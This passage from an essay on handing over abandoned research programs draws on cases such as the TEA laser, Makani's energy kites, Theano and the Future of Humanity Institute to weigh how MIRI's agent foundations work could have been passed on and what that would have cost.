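Defenders of almost any program, including a degenerating one, can appeal to uncertain deadlines, shared errors and low costs. These arguments would have applied to phlogiston in 1800, when a handful of chemists were still trying to revive it. Kitcher thinks it was "no bad thing" that they gave the theory every last chance, and he is probably right, since there were so few of them. Cyc is harder to defend this way because it took up much more labor. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, caution that whatever keeps a field diverse can also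 do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. A good argument for keeping three people on a program therefore doesn't justify keeping thirty, or keeping the three indefinitely.

How much the field loses when a program continues also depends on what its researchers would otherwise do. Kitcher's ten researchers can move freely between programs, but *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, a reply to his paper, notes that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice. When MIRI changed direction in 2020, some people left because the work they were particularly suited for was ending. A mathematician with seven years' experience of tiling may add little to a team that trains large models, so the field loses little by letting that person continue. A talented student could still learn either subject, so the field loses much more by recruiting one into a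 program that is probably failing. Yet without recruits, the program lasts only as long as its veterans do. Recruiting therefore needs better evidence than letting veterans continue, such as new results that outsiders find useful.

How an institution explains its departure can also influence what others do. One commenter on MIRI's strategy update complained that its "giving up" had demoralized young people who might have worked on the problem. Another, who had also been demoralized, replied that people should do what they think will work, not pretend to believe in something to get others to try it. Both concerns are reasonable. An institution can partly address them by explaining why it is stopping and, separately, saying whether it would be glad to see someone else continue and what that person would have to believe or be good at for the attempt to make sense.

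## How can a program be handed over so that its ideas survive?

An institution that explains why it is stopping and welcomes a successor still has to pass on the work. Writing everything down may not be enough, because people who try to continue technical work from documents often fail.

### Lasers that would not work

For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser. The TEA laser ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced it in early 1970, and many papers about it soon followed.

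Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

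Collins later described one cause in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, published in Physics Today. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which resists a sudden surge of current. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, but people with only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a longer wire.

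The builders didn't fully understand their own lasers, so better instructions would not have solved the problem. One of the Canadians noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. Builders also asked for more precision than was needed. One laboratory described the shape of its electrodes with equations and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, a third filed them roughly to shape, and a fourth succeeded with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

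The atomic bomb is a larger example. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi on their research, points out that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the delay can't be attributed to missing know-how alone. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, and the few British scientists who had worked on the bomb could bring back only part of what those people knew.

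### Does this apply to mathematics?

Agent foundations has no apparatus to build, so it might be easier to pass on in writing than experimental work. Collins thought the difference was only one of degree. He argued that all knowledge, "however pure", depends partly on tacit rules, and gave the example of *x* in algebra. A student has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print but may stand for something else in the next problem, and no list of rules covers every case. His argument was philosophical, however, because all his evidence came from experimenters and he admitted that he did not know how to observe the development of theoretical concepts directly.

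In one respect, mathematics is clearly easier to pass on in writing than other research, because a proof can contain everything a reader needs to check it. John Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem about fifty years after its publication, but he had to work out for himself what the theorem should have said.

A mathematician can miss the purpose of a definition and still prove a correct theorem with it, though one that is of no use to anyone. This mistake is harder to notice than a laser builder's, which shows up when the laser doesn't work. So in a mathematical program, tacit knowledge probably matters less for using finished results than for deciding what to prove next. That decision depends on knowing which definitions earlier researchers tried and why they gave them up, which they seldom publish.

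### Makani's energy kites

Makani spent 13 years developing "energy kites", tethered aircraft that flew in loops and generated electricity with rotors on the wing. Its largest, the M600, had a wingspan of 28 meters and could in theory supply about 300 American homes. In 2019 it flew from a floating platform off Norway, and one aircraft sank there. *After Highflyer Crashes, Airborne Wind Energy Regroups* (Weiss, 2021) reports that the M600 produced far less power than its designers had expected. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended its support in February 2020.

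Makani closed that September and gave away almost everything it had. Echeverri (2020), in *Sharing Makani with the world*, announced a three-part report, computer code, flight logs, technical videos and a documentary film. The 1,200-page report discusses nine shortcomings of the M600 and an unfinished design meant to correct them. Makani also promised not to enforce its patents. Weiss counts more than 400 patents and applications, while TU Delft's *13 years of Makani airborne wind energy knowledge available open source* counts 127 patents, presumably without the applications. The backers probably gave up little, since Alphabet was leaving the business and Shell, the other main backer, had no plans to develop the technology either, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Airborne Wind Energy Company Closes Shop, Opens Patents*.

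Kitekraft, a small German company with a similar approach, had started using the material within a week. In *Taking over the Baton from Makani* (2020), it wrote that the release had confirmed many of its assumptions and would probably save it "years of development time". Most of the post is about Makani's failures. For example, the M600 and its smaller predecessors tended to roll to one side while hovering, which led to several crashes and near-crashes, and Makani never solved the problem. Kitekraft explained how its own kite avoided this with a different tether attachment and control flaps in the rotors' airflow.

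The post also advertised Kitekraft's design to investors, so its estimate of the time saved calls for some caution. The company later raised $1.6 million to turn its prototype into a small grid-connected demonstrator, according to TUM's *Kitekraft raises $1.6M to make wind turbines that fly*.

Ampyx Power, a Dutch rival, did not benefit from the release. Its chief executive told Weiss that Makani's fall had neither harmed nor helped his company, because the designs were so different. Ampyx's aircraft took off horizontally and pulled a tether that turned a generator on the ground, rather than carrying generators on board. Silicon Canals reports that the company later went bankrupt after failing to close a €15 million funding round.

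Makani's records are still in use. In *Free-vortex-wake dynamics of airborne wind energy kites in crosswind flight* (October 2026), the Lisbon researchers Tian and Wang rebuilt the M600 as a computer model from Makani's open-source material to study how the disturbed air behind a kite affects that kite and its neighbors. In their simulation, a second M600 flying one loop's width downwind lost 2.2% of its power. These users took warnings from the M600 or used it as a well-documented test case, but none of them revived it.

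### Theano and Arbital

Theano was a software library for building neural networks, made at MILA, Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. It represented a whole calculation as a graph, which it could rearrange before running it. Grabowski and Vieira recount in *Recent Developments in Pytensor, the Successor Package to Theano* that after MILA officially stopped development in 2018, the developers of PyMC, a tool for Bayesian statistics, copied the code and continued developing it. They renamed it twice before settling on PyTensor.

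The graphs turned out to suit statistics very well. Suppose a statistician describes a coin that lands heads with unknown probability *p*, and then ten tosses of it. From a description like this, PyTensor can work out how well each value of *p* explains a result of seven heads, which apart from a constant is

7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*).

The statistician never has to derive the formula, which matters much more in models with hundreds of unknown quantities. The library's developers were still presenting new features at EuroSciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software. The old code page, MILA's *Theano*, has a link to PyTensor and a notice that MILA has stopped work on it. MILA handed over working code to people who needed it and could maintain it, but for statistics rather than the neural networks it had been built for.

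**Arbital**, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014 as a successor to Wikipedia, left text rather than software. Its development stopped in 2017. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment. By early 2025 nobody could log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the team behind LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and related subjects, worked with MIRI to move the public pages to the forum. Some of Arbital's features survive only in read-only form. LessWrong had done something similar on a smaller scale when Ought, the nonprofit that tested factored cognition, shut down a prediction service the forum had been using.

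After the pages were moved, readers still had no guide to where to start. The pages had no set order, and few people had read them. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* explains that the LessWrong team picked about twenty and arranged them with the help of paid test readers. It is too early to say whether this will lead to new research, and researchers were already working on some of the ideas, such as mild optimization.

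### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Oxford institute mainly passed on people and topics. It had practice at this because it usually started work on a neglected subject and handed it over once others took it seriously. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021, three years before the institute closed. The team moved as a working group to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

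Most of the others left one at a time. Sandberg writes that the institute lost its lead researchers, and especially its junior ones, because of the freeze on hiring and fundraising. Meanwhile, a large part of a £13.3 million grant, then the biggest in the faculty's history, remained unspent. In 2022 the institute also lost the ability to update its website. It deposited Sandberg's final report in Oxford's research archive four days before closing, so readers can find it without the website.

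The report includes a section on what the institute did badly, such as growing to around 40 staff without developing a suitable structure. It expresses more doubt about whether anyone could copy what the institute did well. One member told Sandberg that the results depended on unusual people and a particular intellectual culture. A manager who copied only the organization chart would be practicing a "cargo cult", imitating the form without what made it work.

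### What an alignment organization can do

In the cases that went best, the successors already existed and knew what they wanted. Kitekraft was already building a kite and the PyMC developers already had users, whereas Arbital's pages decayed for years before anyone with the means moved them. An alignment organization about to drop an agenda should therefore look for possible successors first and ask them what they would use. It can then take seven steps.

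| Step | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the reasons for stopping | Argument alone | Leaders' time, some embarrassment |
| Write up failures and open problems | Kitekraft's account of using Makani's report | Weeks or months of researchers' time |
| Release unpublished work where safe | Later use of Makani's records | Checking it for dangers and sorting it |
| Fund a transition | Indirect, from studies of late grants | Salaries |
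| Offer fiscal sponsorship | Argument alone, apart from one researcher's difficulties without it | Administration and legal responsibility |
| Archive material | Arbital and the cybernetics papers | Small, but someone has to organize it |
| Train newcomers | Collins's laser builders, and two students of tiling | Experts' time |

**Reasons for stopping** are useful to a successor if they distinguish between a flaw in the theory, poor execution and a better use for the money. The usual failure is to write them too vaguely or too late. *Arbital postmortem* goes through events in order and adds reflections on what to do differently, and three colleagues reviewed the text. But most of the events were at least a year old when it was written, and it warns that some dates are fuzzy. Nobody has tested whether successors do better when they have such a document.

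**Write-ups of failures** tend to leave out whatever their authors think is obvious, as the circuit diagrams left out the length of the wire. An organization could look for these gaps by asking an outsider to continue the work from the write-up alone, while the authors are still around to see where the outsider gets stuck. For a mathematical agenda, the write-up should include definitions that failed and the counterexamples that ruled them out. It should also distinguish problems that people tried and failed to solve from those nobody had time to try.

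**Unpublished work** can be hard for a successor to use if there is too much of it. Makani's report came with an explanation of what had gone wrong, but a folder of 1,000 unsorted notes might take longer to understand than the ideas would take to rediscover. In AI, safety is a harder problem than volume, because a note on why a training method failed may also help someone build a more capable system, and publication cannot be undone. If the organization is unsure whether to publish, it can show the material to a few trusted researchers.

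**Transition money** pays people to keep working while they look for a new funder. As the research on late medical grants showed, even a short gap can drive people out of science. Those grants did eventually arrive, so the research is only a rough guide to what happens when a funder leaves for good. Researchers can waste transition money by finishing old projects first and looking for a new funder only in the last month.

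Fiscal sponsorship would have saved Abram Demski some trouble after MIRI declined to provide it. But a host institution can also hold a project up. Sandberg reports that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails before the Future of Humanity Institute could spend it. A reluctant sponsor may be worse than none, so it makes sense to agree in advance how quickly the sponsor will pay bills and how the project can leave.

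Archives fail when they depend on one person or one website, as with the autopoiesis collection, whose owner's hosting plan expired. X's *The Makani Collection* links to a second copy of all its material on the Internet Archive, which is an easy precaution. A short guide to an archive's contents is almost as useful as a second copy, especially for readers who never met the people who made the archive.

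**Training** is the only one of the seven steps that directly passes on tacit knowledge, but it can use up the time of the people who are hardest to replace. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted his development program for a full year, while he traveled 86,000 miles. In agent foundations, Demski teaches, and the Dovetail fellowship also trains newcomers. One Dovetail fellow, who introduced himself in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, was extending earlier results on which agents must contain a model of the world. Training fails if the students have no way to continue afterward, and AFFINE's participants also face that danger.

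A program is easier to hand over before people leave. Makani's engineers had about seven months between the announcement and the release. The Future of Humanity Institute lost control of its website about two years before it closed.

### What would it cost?

Salaries are the largest expense. Suppose that MIRI had paid three agent foundations researchers for one more year when it ended the program in 2024, at an assumed $200,000 each including benefits. That comes to $600,000, and MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year, so the share is

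600,000 / 5,600,000 ≈ 11%.

This is a substantial sum for a small nonprofit, though MIRI could have afforded it. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve and to spend $6.5–7 million in the following year. An extra $600,000 would have made its reserves run out about a month sooner. This is partly hindsight, because MIRI aims to keep at least two years of reserves and earlier in 2024 it had expected to end the year below that level. Lower spending and a good year on the stock market left it with more than it had expected.

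It also didn't know whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for its new work on communication and policy, so it had good reason to be careful with its savings.

Cheaper versions are possible. Demski put his own needs at $144,000 a year. At that rate, three people would have cost $432,000 for a year, or just under 8% of MIRI's spending. Six months at the higher rate would have cost $300,000, or about 5%.

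The cheapest version would be to pay each of the three researchers for 100 hours, after they had left, to answer questions from anyone trying to continue the work. At $100 an hour, roughly the same rate of pay, this comes to $30,000, about half of one percent. Collins's study suggests that this could be good value, even though it would not support anyone's research. When an unusually detailed article about building a TEA laser finally appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, one American laboratory decided to follow it. Its staff first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes out of a different material.

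### Reasons to refuse

An institution may have good reasons, such as secrecy, to refuse some or all of this. Mackenzie and Spinardi hoped that the world could disarm and let the skills of bomb designers die out, so that anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to redo much of the original work. They found that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was shrinking fast. If a laboratory believes that an abandoned program would mainly help people build dangerous AI, it should not train successors or pay for a transition, and the loss of tacit knowledge is an advantage.

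MIRI could perhaps have said more about how its secret program went wrong without describing the method. Even that could reveal something, since news that an approach almost worked may encourage others to try it. MIRI's leaders are in the best position to judge, but they also have the most to lose from a frank account, so it would help if an outsider they trust also reviewed the material.

Protecting a reputation is a less admirable motive, though not always a selfish one. A fiscal sponsor takes on legal responsibility for a project it doesn't direct, and donors may wonder why an organization still sponsors research it calls hopeless. These concerns can justify arranging another sponsor or setting an end date, but not withholding records. Publishing failures may also be less embarrassing than leaders fear. Kitekraft called Makani's release "incredibly generous" in a post that went through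 Makani's mistakes one by one.

The hardest reason to answer is that the institution doesn't believe in the work. If MIRI's leaders were right that agent foundations would not produce significant results in time, giving its researchers $600,000 would have left $600,000 less for something they thought had a better chance. A generous transition can also keep talented people in a failing program for another year. An institution doesn't owe its successors a share of its budget just because it once employed them.

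But the steps vary widely in cost and in how much confidence in the program they require. Paying a year of salaries makes sense only if the institution thinks the program has a reasonable chance of succeeding elsewhere. A clear statement of reasons, a sorted archive and permission to use the material are worth providing even if it thinks the chance is one in fifty, because they cost little and the institution could be wrong. If it is right, they are still useful as a warning to the next person who has the same idea.
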